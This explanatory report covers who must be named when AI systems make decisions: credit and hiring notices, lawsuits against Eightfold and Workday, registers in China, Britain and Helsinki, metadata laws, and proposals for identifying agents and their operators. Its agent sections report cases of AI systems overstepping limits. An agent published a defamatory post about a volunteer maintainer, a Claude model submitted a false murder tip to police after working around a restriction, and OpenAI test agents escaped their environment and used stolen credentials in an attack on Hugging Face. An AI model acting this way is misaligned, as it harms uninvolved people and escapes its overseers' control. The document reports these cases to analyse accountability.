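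Even so, the right to dispute a report might not help her. It covers information that is wrong or incomplete, and everything B knows about her could be correct. She did have a month without income. The mistake is in what B's model infers from that month, and she can't fix that by correcting her file.

D has to tell her much less if B is not a consumer reporting agency. Under the U.S. Code, D must tell her that she can ask in writing, within 60 days, for the reasons. If she asks, D has to disclose only "the nature of the information" it received, not who supplied it.

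The translator can't sue if D leaves out the notice, because only government agencies can enforce these refusal duties. D also escapes liability if it shows it had reasonable procedures for complying. Other parts of the Act are easier for individuals to enforce. A company that wilfully breaks them owes each person either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. In a class action with 100,000 people, the fixed sums alone would total between $10 million and $100 million.

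### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a Californian company that scores job applicants for employers, may decide whether suppliers like B are consumer reporting agencies. Two applicants filed it in January 2026. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) describe how they believe the scoring works. A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job description. The software then works out features such as overlapping skills, likely future job titles and resemblance to the employer's best staff. Finally, it combines these into a prediction based on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, and gives it as a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

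In December 2025 Erin Kistler applied to PayPal for product manager jobs and did not get an interview. The application link included "eightfold.ai/careers", so Eightfold's name was on her screen. But she says nobody gave her Eightfold's address or telephone number, or told her it would produce a report on her. A name in a web address is a poor substitute for a notice because it doesn't tell the applicant what the company does.

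The complaint's main argument runs:

1. A company is a consumer reporting agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for payment, in order to supply reports to others.
2. A report includes any communication about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an employer expects to use in deciding whether to hire her.
3. Eightfold gathers information from applicants, employers and public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and turns it into a score.
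4. Employers use the score to decide whom to consider.
5. So Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and its scores are consumer reports.

Eightfold rejects this description of its business. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses what applicants provide. It also says its platform uses only data that candidates intentionally share or its customers supply. If that is true, the score looks more like an employer's own notes on a candidate than a background check. The applicants' allegations are still unproven, but they rest partly on Eightfold's own privacy policy and marketing, including a claim to learn from more than 1.5 billion data points.

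In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that a company could be a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a summary by a law firm that advises employers, points out that this didn't change the Act, so the court must interpret it for itself. The judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled about a month later, when the firm wrote its summary.

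A ruling on training data would matter a great deal for B. When the translator applies, B sees only what D sends, so on Eightfold's reading B only supplies software. But B trained its model on old lending records about other people, and the withdrawn guidance suggests that this could be enough to make B an agency. D would then have to name B in the notice for every refusal based on B's recommendation. The notice would not have to name Lab A either way, because Lab A trained a general-purpose model and does not supply reports on anyone.

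The suit also shows a way round the ban on suing over missing refusal notices, because Kistler and Bhaumik rely on separate duties that apply before an employer rejects anyone. For example, an agency may supply a hiring report only after the employer certifies that it has told the applicant about the report and got her permission. A similar Californian law requires employers to identify the agency and give its contact details. An individual who sues under that law can claim at least $10,000.

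### Mobley v. Workday

A rejected applicant who learns the vendor's name may still have no claim against it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns whether applicants have such a claim. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Three more named applicants have joined him.

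Workday argued that it only supplies software, but in July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be independently liable under the discrimination laws if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the decision if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. Seyfarth, another law firm, quotes the court as saying that Workday's tools allegedly "perform a traditional hiring function".

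On 22 June 2026, the court went further and rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment discrimination law must depend on its customers' liability. The judge reasoned that the law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The judge also let applicants use the law for jobs outside California, since Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. If the ruling holds, an applicant wouldn't first have to prove a case against each employer.

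But the vendor isn't responsible for everything its software does. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) emphasises that the age claim covers only people whose applications went through AI features that the employer had switched on. If the employer chose the screening criteria itself, Workday is no more responsible for the results than a spreadsheet maker would be.

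This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, and it would work for the loan too. If D had typed "refuse anyone with a month without income" into B's software, D should answer for the rule. But B's model learned the rule from B's records, so B should answer for it. The case wouldn't help the translator, because it concerns hiring, and American discrimination law doesn't protect people for being self-employed.

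The Workday case also shows how little a rejected applicant can find out from the vendor's name alone. She can't tell whether the employer had switched on the AI. In July 2025 the court told the parties to agree on a date for Workday to hand over a list of customers that had enabled AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. But in 2026 it refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. Strydom explains that the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. The court also let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool because the company's lawyers had used them to give legal advice, though Epstein Becker Green notes that the facts about how the tools perform remain open to discovery.

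The court has not found that Workday's tools discriminate. The applicants now want to run the case as a full class action. Workday opposed this in a filing on 10 November 2026, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Notices that name the product

Several states have recently required employers to tell applicants about AI, but few require them to name a company. Illinois came closest to requiring this. Since January 2026, its law has required employers to tell applicants and staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. In May, the state's human rights department proposed rules that would have required the notice to identify the product and its developer. The department withdrew them on 2 June and had not published a replacement when Epstein Becker Green wrote. Employers must still give notice, but there is no settled rule about whom it must name.

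Connecticut's new law will require less. From October 2027, an employer using automated technology in decisions such as hiring must give its own contact details and the technology's trade name, but not the maker's legal name. An applicant can often find the maker by searching for the trade name, as with Workday, but this would fail if the employer bought a product under a private brand, as D might do with "Bank D LoanAssist". The state's attorney general will enforce the rule and, until the end of 2027, must give employers a chance to correct violations before acting against them.

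A bipartisan draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but would let them regulate how employers and others use AI. It would probably allow Connecticut's notice, but might bar a state rule that made Lab A identify itself as a developer.

### The health-records rule

A federal health rule requires something closer to a full label, though for doctors rather than patients. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health-record software have had to provide information about the prediction tools they supply with it, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The information includes the developer's name and contact details, who funded the tool, how the developer trained and tested it, and when users should not rely on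 it.

Doctors can look up the name in the record software. A software company that leaves it out risks losing its certification. That is a serious threat because hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The rule has a large gap, since it doesn't require the same information about tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately.

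Giving the name to doctors makes sense, because a doctor who sees several odd predictions is more likely than any one patient to suspect the tool. But if the tool misses the translator's sepsis, she has no right under this rule to learn who made it. She would have to ask the hospital or find out through a lawsuit.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in the rules for health software. They stay in force unless the department finalizes the proposal. If they were dropped, hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

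### China's registers

China comes closer than the United States to requiring apps to name the model inside them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In April 2024 the regulator began publishing a list of these services. It also told companies to display in their apps the name and filing number of the registered model they use, prominently or on a page of product details. By the end of 2024 the national list contained 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 apps or functions, which build on models already on the list.

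A user can therefore check an app's claim against a government list. If Cursor had launched Composer 2 as a public chatbot in China and called Kimi through an API without retraining it, the app would have had to name Kimi. The result is less clear when a company retrains a model and registers it under its own name. The instruction requires the app to name only the registered model, so a Chinese version of B could register "B Lending Assistant" and leave out Lab A, whose model it was built from.

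China's older register covers algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had ten working days from launch to file their name, the type of algorithm and its use. They must also display their filing number and a link to the public entry. In January 2023 China extended the register to algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, and companies that only supply the technology for these must file too. The published lists show each company's name, its product and whether it provides the service or supports it technically, so a customer could find both the brand they use and a supplier behind it.

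The rules for the algorithm register allow the regulator to issue a warning and order a correction. A company that refuses, or commits a serious violation, can face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. For a large company, losing permission to update or offer its service is a greater threat than a fine this small.

These registers would probably not cover the loan, because B's model recommends approval or refusal and doesn't publish anything that could influence public opinion. They are more likely to cover a bank's general chatbot, even though a wrong refusal harms customers more than an awkward chatbot reply. China designed the registers mainly to supervise what people read and watch. The public can find some names in them, but the government can also use them to identify which companies to press when it dislikes an answer. That is a drawback of registration in a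 country that censors political speech. Another country could copy the notice inside the app without copying the approval process.

### Public bodies in Britain and Helsinki

Britain has concentrated on the state's own use of algorithms. Records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard name the organisation in charge, its senior responsible owner and its suppliers. The standard began as a voluntary scheme in 2021. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments, and later set out how it applies to other national bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. Departments publish their records on the government's website but don't have to send them to the people a tool affects.

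Besides the supplier's name, the fuller template has entries for how the department bought the tool, what access the supplier has to government data, and the model's name and version. If D were a government department, a careful official could name A's model in this last entry, since the supplier field leaves it out.

Compliance was slow at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 government bodies said they were already using AI, and many of them had more than one use. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the standard covers some simpler algorithms and exempts some AI tools, but 33 records was clearly too few for the whole of central government. The collection has grown since then.

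A missing record has no direct legal consequence, because the standard is government policy, not a statute. It sets no fine and gives the public no right to demand a record. Someone who suspects that a department used an algorithm can make a freedom of information request, complain to her member of parliament or challenge the decision in court, but each takes longer without a published record. The standard doesn't apply if D is a private British bank.

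The cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam opened similar registers in September 2020. Each entry in Helsinki's describes one service, such as a chatbot that answers questions about parking or health centres, and gives the city department responsible, its contact details and information about the data and human oversight. Residents can also send feedback. Helsinki's register is easier for them to use than a national collection of technical records because they can start with the service they know.

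Helsinki publishes these entries voluntarily and has only a few, so a resident can't conclude from a missing entry that no algorithm was involved. The city will also have to register its high-risk systems in the EU database once those duties apply, which should make some omissions easier to notice. The British standard has no comparable second register.

### Names inside files

California and China also require companies to embed a name in their AI's output. California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly available in the state. They must embed the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier as hidden information in the images, video and audio their systems create. They must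 also offer a free tool that reads this information.

Under the law, a company that licenses its system to another must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that the licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. State and local lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large online platforms must also show users whether a file carries such information.

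China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. A provider must put its name or code in the metadata of AI-generated files, along with a content number and a statement that AI made the content. Platforms that distribute the files must check for this metadata and add their own name or code. The rules prohibit maliciously removing or forging the labels, and several government agencies punish violations under existing laws.

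California's law requires disclosure of the system and its version, which an investigator needs in order to test the right model. China's also covers text files and requires a record of the platform that spread the content, but a provider may use a code that means nothing to an ordinary reader. Neither law requires the base model's name, so a company that builds an image generator on someone else's model can name itself without naming that model.

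Suppose a swindler sends the translator an AI-generated voice message that imitates an employee of D and asks for a fee to reopen her application. Unless someone had removed the metadata, it could show which company's system produced the voice, but not who typed the instructions. California keeps personal information out of the public detection tool's results, which protects ordinary users but means that the victim must ask the police to find the swindler. California's law doesn't cover text, so D's refusal letter would need no hidden name even if AI had written all of it.

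### Filing with New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires developers to give names to a regulator. The Act is mainly meant to make developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under amendments made in 2026, large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, listing their business names and addresses, main owners and contact people. A company that fails to file can be fined.

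The duty covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. B and D would be far below that threshold, and A would be covered only if it were among the largest laboratories. The filing could matter after a serious incident, when officials need to reach someone with authority within hours and can't rely on a general support address. Knowing the owners also helps if a developer hides behind a subsidiary, though the translator has no use for a list of A's shareholders.

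Congress is also more likely to override New York's filing requirement than a requirement to notify customers, because the filing requirement regulates developers rather than how a bank or employer uses their models. If the draft federal bill passed in its June form, the dispute would be over whether requiring a developer to be identified counts as regulating development.

These rules reach different people, so a country could reasonably use several at once:

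| Method | Whom it names, and where | Who can use the name | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the affected person | The credit agency in an American refusal notice; the registered model in a Chinese app | The customer, without searching | American agencies can enforce the credit notice, but the customer can't sue over it; China's regulator can order a correction |
| Public register | The provider and some technical suppliers in China; the department and its suppliers in Britain; the city department in Helsinki | Anyone who knows which system or service to look up | Warnings and possible fines in China; no direct penalty in Britain or Helsinki |
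| File metadata | The AI provider, and in California also the system and version, inside generated media | Someone with the original file and a suitable tool | $5,000 per violation per day in California; penalties under existing laws in China |
| Filing with a regulator | Large developers, their owners and contacts in New York, from 2027 | Mainly state officials | Fines |

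## Who answers for an AI agent whose operator is unknown?

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as browsing websites, sending emails and writing code, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it instructions and access. Naming rules usually protect people who have dealt with a company, such as borrowers or job applicants, but an agent can harm people who have had no such dealings.

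Suppose an AI agent publishes a post under an invented name, falsely claiming that a translator passes off machine translations as her own work, and she loses two clients. She never accepted any terms of use and saw no product label. The agent may use one company's model and free software written by volunteers, and run on a rented server for an operator who gave nobody a real name. A very similar case occurred in February 2026.

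### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounts, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small code change, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and the project had set this beginner-level task aside for people who were learning. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking Shambaugh by name.

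Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reconstructs the agent's activity from public records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours in, and an apology appeared on its blog before the 59 hours were over. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

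The agent's operator, who never publicly gave a name, came forward about six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator could post on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of control over the account, but nobody could verify the rest of the story.

By the operator's account, the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to other tools and lets it work continuously. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for six more days.

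Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. The activity record is evidence of automation, but it can't show whether the operator typed an instruction before the attack.

This uncertainty matters less than it seems to in deciding who should answer. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent was a tool. If not, the operator still let an agent publish without review, with a personality file that included the line "Don't stand down". By Thompson's standard, the operator should have expected some mistake of this kind. According to a comment posted from the agent's account, an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But an operator can also switch it off,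 and the account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

Nguyen and colleagues used this incident to test their framework of conditions that make accountability impossible. They write that the operator was unidentifiable for "over a week", which understates the problem, since the operator was still unidentified after coming forward anonymously. They also argue that the agent's human persona came from OpenClaw's default settings and not from a deliberate disguise. This seems only partly right, because the operator gave the agent separate accounts to keep personal data from leaking.

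Other parties had information that could help identify the operator. The model companies presumably had account details and part of the agent's conversations. GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent submitted its work and published its blog, could see all its public activity there. OpenClaw's developers probably knew least, since anyone can download the software. Its licence also disclaims liability. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to hand over its records. That takes time and money, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address.

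### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A known operator can also fail to tell people who is responsible for its agent. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, at the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

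According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Philadelphia police didn't know about Claude's false homicide tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

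Anthropic both developed and operated the model, so there was no doubt about who should answer. It reported the incident itself, explained that Claude tends to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. The police could publicly demand better safeguards from Anthropic, whereas Shambaugh had no identifiable company to address.

But for 81 days the police had no reason to contact Anthropic. An identifier in the form might have let them do so in July, though only if someone had looked at a message marked as spam. Better monitoring at Anthropic would have been more reliable. A legal deadline for telling affected outsiders could also help. European data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a similar rule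 for agents would do little about slow detection.

Anthropic disclosed another case at the same time, in which its model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The company said it had notified every agency involved, but it did not publicly name the website. The agencies could therefore ask questions, but people who use the site couldn't tell whether the incident concerned them.

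### California's case against OpenAI

A much more serious incident, a cyberattack in July 2026 on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, led to a lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

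The state says OpenAI removed or omitted safeguards during testing and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI itself says it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its complaint, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which directly counters Matthias's argument from unpredictability.

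*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about agents in general. In negligence law, a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. The paper argues that after several published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, a company that deploys an agent ought to know that this can happen. This seems right for a company whose business is testing agents, but it is less clear for a hobbyist who has not read about those incidents.

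The state is suing OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business; OpenAI Group PBC, the business itself; and "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies whose names the state doesn't yet know.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. The state also seeks repayment of money people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

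*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. The court could count violations differently, such as one per misleading statement, but the court-ordered changes and the profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

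The suit also illustrates how little knowing a company's name achieves on its own. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, and it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows that Bonta was still making the case for the suit in his newsletter a week after filing it.

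Most proposals for identifying agents are meant for people in Shambaugh's position. Unlike Hugging Face, he had no wealthy company to complain to and no state government willing to sue one.

### Identifiers and proof of authority

Ordinary login systems and activity logs are built on the assumption that an identifiable human performs each action online. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a workshop, describes how this assumption fails when agents work across several tools and organisations. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity that courts and regulators might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human or company behind it, while "thick" identity tells one agent from another, which is difficult because agents can copy, split and merge. The translator mainly needs thin identity,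 since she wants a person who can remove the post and pay her.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need external systems and protocols as well as training to behave well. One such system is an agent identifier, a code attached to an agent's messages that leads to a record of its operator and a contact address. Anyone could copy a plain code, so the agent's software would also add a digital signature to each message, which the receiving website could check. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way in 2025.

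A signature of this kind may identify only the company that supplies the agent. Delegation credentials would also show who gave the agent its authority. If the translator sent an agent to find her a loan, the process might run:

1. An issuer that has checked the translator's identity, such as a government login service, links a signing key to her.
2. She signs a credential that lets one agent request loans of up to €10,000 from three named lenders until Friday.
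3. The agent shows this credential to Bank D and signs its request with its own key.
4. D checks both signatures, the date and the limits. It would reject a request for €50,000.
5. If the agent passes part of the job to another company's agent, it adds a second credential with narrower limits, and D can follow the chain back to the translator.

One request may now involve several companies' agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent splits a task and delegates the parts to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that current legal proposals assume a single agent, and that lawmakers should require traceability before harms force courts to improvise.

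Technical standards already cover some of this. The Model Context Protocol, revised in July 2026, covers how agents connect to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol covers how they communicate with each other, and separate standards cover logins and permissions. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Blycha and colleagues find that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that authority was valid. For example, if a junior employee at D signed a credential letting an agent approve million-euro loans, the signature would be genuine even though the employee had no authority to grant that power.

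Agent makers have voluntarily disclosed little. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Most also had no documented practice of telling outsiders by default that they were dealing with an AI. The index covers only what companies publish, so some may test more than it shows, but an outsider who receives a strange message from an agent has only that public information.

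### Registering agents

*Governing agentic AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the abstract of a law article that tests five legal theories, including negligence and strict liability, on different kinds of agent. All five fail for agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, because there is nobody to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person would allow it to be named in a lawsuit, but would not provide a representative, any money or a way to stop the agent. Registration would require identification before an agent could operate.

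The article proposes six layers instead, borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. For the agent that attacked the translator, they might work like this:

| Layer | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Registration | The operator enters the agent and a legal name in a register before letting it act online |
| Identification | The agent's posts carry its registration number |
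| Verification | The website checks that the number is genuine and belongs to this agent |
| Financial responsibility | The operator carries insurance, so the translator can collect even if the operator has no money |
| Lifecycle traceability | Records show who ran the agent, and on which model, on the day of the post |
| Suspension | An authority cancels the registration, and websites stop accepting the agent |

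Insurance and suspension can do things a label can't. Suspension, for example, could stop an agent whose operator had died or disappeared. The traceability records would have been especially useful in Shambaugh's case because the operator kept changing models.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious register. It would link every AI system to at least one identified person or company. Whenever an agent acted, software would check its authority and the applicable legal rules, and revoking that authority would stop the agent. They suggest that organisations admit only registered agents, which could give operators a reason to register even without a fine. But they list participants outside the system as a limit of the proposal, and testing in practice as an open question. Turning "do not defame anyone" into a rule that software can check also seems much harder than enforcing a spending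 limit.

### Making hosts find the operator

A government could also require hosts to know who runs an agent. A host would verify the operator's identity when opening an account, keep a record that links the account to the agent, and give the operator's name to a court on request. Shambaugh wants rules on identification, operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms must enforce.

This proposal depends heavily on which host has the duty. A company that rents out servers knows who pays for the machine but may not know that an agent runs on it. A model company can read the requests it receives, but if the operator rotates between providers, each sees only some of them. The website that publishes the agent's work is usually better placed to carry out the duty. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub hosted the code proposal, the comments and the blog, so a duty on GitHub alone would have covered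 every public action in the dispute.

Legislators could strengthen the duty by copying the EU's rule for distributors of defective products, which would make a host liable if it couldn't name the operator within a month. The translator would then have someone to claim from, but every host would also have a strong reason to demand identity documents from all its users or to ban agents. A milder rule would make a host liable only if it ignored a complaint or kept no records.

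### Dishonest operators

A dishonest operator could get around any of these systems by registering a false name, borrowing someone else's or stealing a credential. OpenAI said that its agents used stolen credentials in the attack on Hugging Face. At first, a stolen credential is worse than no identification, because it leads investigators to the victim of the theft. Short expiry dates and narrow limits on credentials reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

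An operator could also pass the agent off as a human. A website that requires agents to be registered would still let in an unregistered one that claimed to be a person. To keep it out, the website would have to verify its human users too.

An operator who runs an open-weight model at home leaves less evidence, because no model company has an account in the operator's name and no cloud company has a payment record. Shambaugh points out that the major labs' safeguards don't help with such models either. Tests on the agent's writing might reveal the base model, but thousands of people could have downloaded it.

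Even so, an agent run from home has to use somebody else's service to reach the translator, whether that is a website that will publish the post, an email provider or a social network. This is the best argument for putting the tracing duty on publishing platforms, although an operator can look for a platform in a country that doesn't enforce such rules.

These remedies would therefore work best against carelessness, which is still a large part of the problem. OpenClaw could ask for a contact address during installation, and many hobbyists would probably supply one, but a determined harasser could delete that step from the code in minutes.

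### The privacy of lawful users

Most people who use agents harm nobody, and an identifier could reveal a lot about them. Suppose the translator asks an agent to compare debt advisers, read about a medical symptom and look for a divorce lawyer. If the agent shows every website the same identifier, the companies that run those sites could combine their records and learn about all three.

AI Frontiers reports proposals from a workshop on agent identification that try to avoid this. Identifiers should collect little data, with clear rules on who may use it and why, and a system should be able to connect an agent to a human without disclosing who that is. For example, an issuer could verify the translator once and keep her name sealed. Each website would receive a different code and proof that a verified person is responsible for the agent. If the agent defamed someone, a court could order the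 issuer to reveal the name. American drone registration already works roughly this way.

The identification system would also have to keep track of agents as people copy, split and merge them. If the translator's agent makes ten copies of itself, all ten should be traceable to her, but she should be able to revoke one without stopping the rest. The issuer would attract hackers, and a government hostile to its critics could demand that the issuer hand over names. Splitting the sealed record between two independent bodies would make both kinds of abuse harder.

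Shambaugh's conduct suggests that redress doesn't require publishing an operator's name. He found clues to the operator's location and demographics but withheld them because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. A court that knew the name could have ordered the operator to take down the post and pay damages without exposing them to public harassment.

The case for verification also depends on what an agent does. An agent that only reads public pages can do much less harm to strangers than one that publishes claims about people, spends money or sends information to the police. Verifying only the second group would not affect most ordinary browsing. Verification would still be difficult on police forms, because many tip lines let human witnesses remain anonymous for their safety, and an operator could exploit that by telling an agent to pose as a witness.

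## Should individual designers and managers be named, or only companies?

Laws on AI mostly name companies. The people in them who choose the training data or approve a release usually stay anonymous. In April 2023, proposals in three parts of the world briefly seemed likely to change that.

### What the 2023 proposals asked for

Semafor's *Governments want to know the identity of AI developers* reported that early proposals in China, the European Union and the United States called for companies to identify who develops and trains their algorithms. The original documents give little support to the article's view that this meant naming individuals.

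The American proposal was ambiguous. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, was circulating a framework for AI legislation that would require "the identification of who trained the algorithm", according to Axios' *Schumer lays groundwork for Congress to regulate AI* (2023). This could mean a company or its staff. The Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, lists four guardrails, "Who, Where, How, and Protect", but doesn't define "Who".

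By June, Schumer had dropped the "Who" from the April list. In a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he wanted users to be able to find out where an AI system's answer came from, but he did not ask companies to identify who had trained the system. Congress never turned the April list into law.

China's draft rules of 11 April required providers to disclose the intended users of their AI services. Semafor took the clause to mean that companies must disclose the people responsible for generating AI content, but the translation in Stanford DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) refers to "the user groups, occasions, and uses for their services". The draft's real-name rule also applied to users. The provider, which could be an organisation or an individual,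 was responsible for the content. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August and kept both the clause on user groups and the provider's responsibility.

The European document, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), was a policy brief by AI researchers, with more than 50 signatories. It argued that the AI Act should cover the original developers of general-purpose models and that those companies must answer for their data and design choices. Otherwise, it warned, large developers would sell unbranded models and leave smaller customers with the responsibility. It did not ask for individuals to be named. The duties the EU adopted for these developers bind companies.

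One signatory, Mehtab Khan, then a fellow at Yale, went further in interviews. According to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, Khan thought regulators should consider who was involved in collecting the data and training the technology.

### Khan's case and Mittelsteadt's objections

Khan told Semafor that "values are embedded in the design choices". Someone decides which data to use and which errors are acceptable, and examining that process could clarify who might be responsible for later harm. In the loan example, someone at Firm B decided that the old lending records were good enough to train on.

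This is a good reason for B to record who made each decision, but a weaker reason to publish the names. Suppose B's head of data is called Novak. The translator would learn almost nothing about her refusal from that name. It would mainly help an investigator who wants to ask Novak why B used those records.

Matt Mittelsteadt, an AI policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made three objections to naming programmers. People who dislike how a chatbot behaves could harass the engineers who built it. China or another foreign adversary could use the names to monitor or target American developers. And engineers might avoid the field if working in it meant disclosing their names to the government or the public.

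The danger of harassment is the most serious of these. Mittelsteadt thought harassment "almost certainly would happen", given the existing political anger about chatbots. Engineers would get the abuse at home, without the staff a company can hire to deal with it.

Many AI researchers already sign papers and list their employers online, which weakens the argument about foreign targeting. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published a month before these proposals, credited its contributors by team. A compulsory list would still expose people who had chosen to stay private, and it would show a spy exactly who worked on what. Mittelsteadt worried that naming engineers would deter them but offered no evidence, and public credit might attract some people.

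Khan accepted that naming developers raises privacy and security problems, and questioned whether named developers could be liable for false or offensive output. As a possible solution, she suggested that designated government agencies receive and vet the public's requests for information about engineers.

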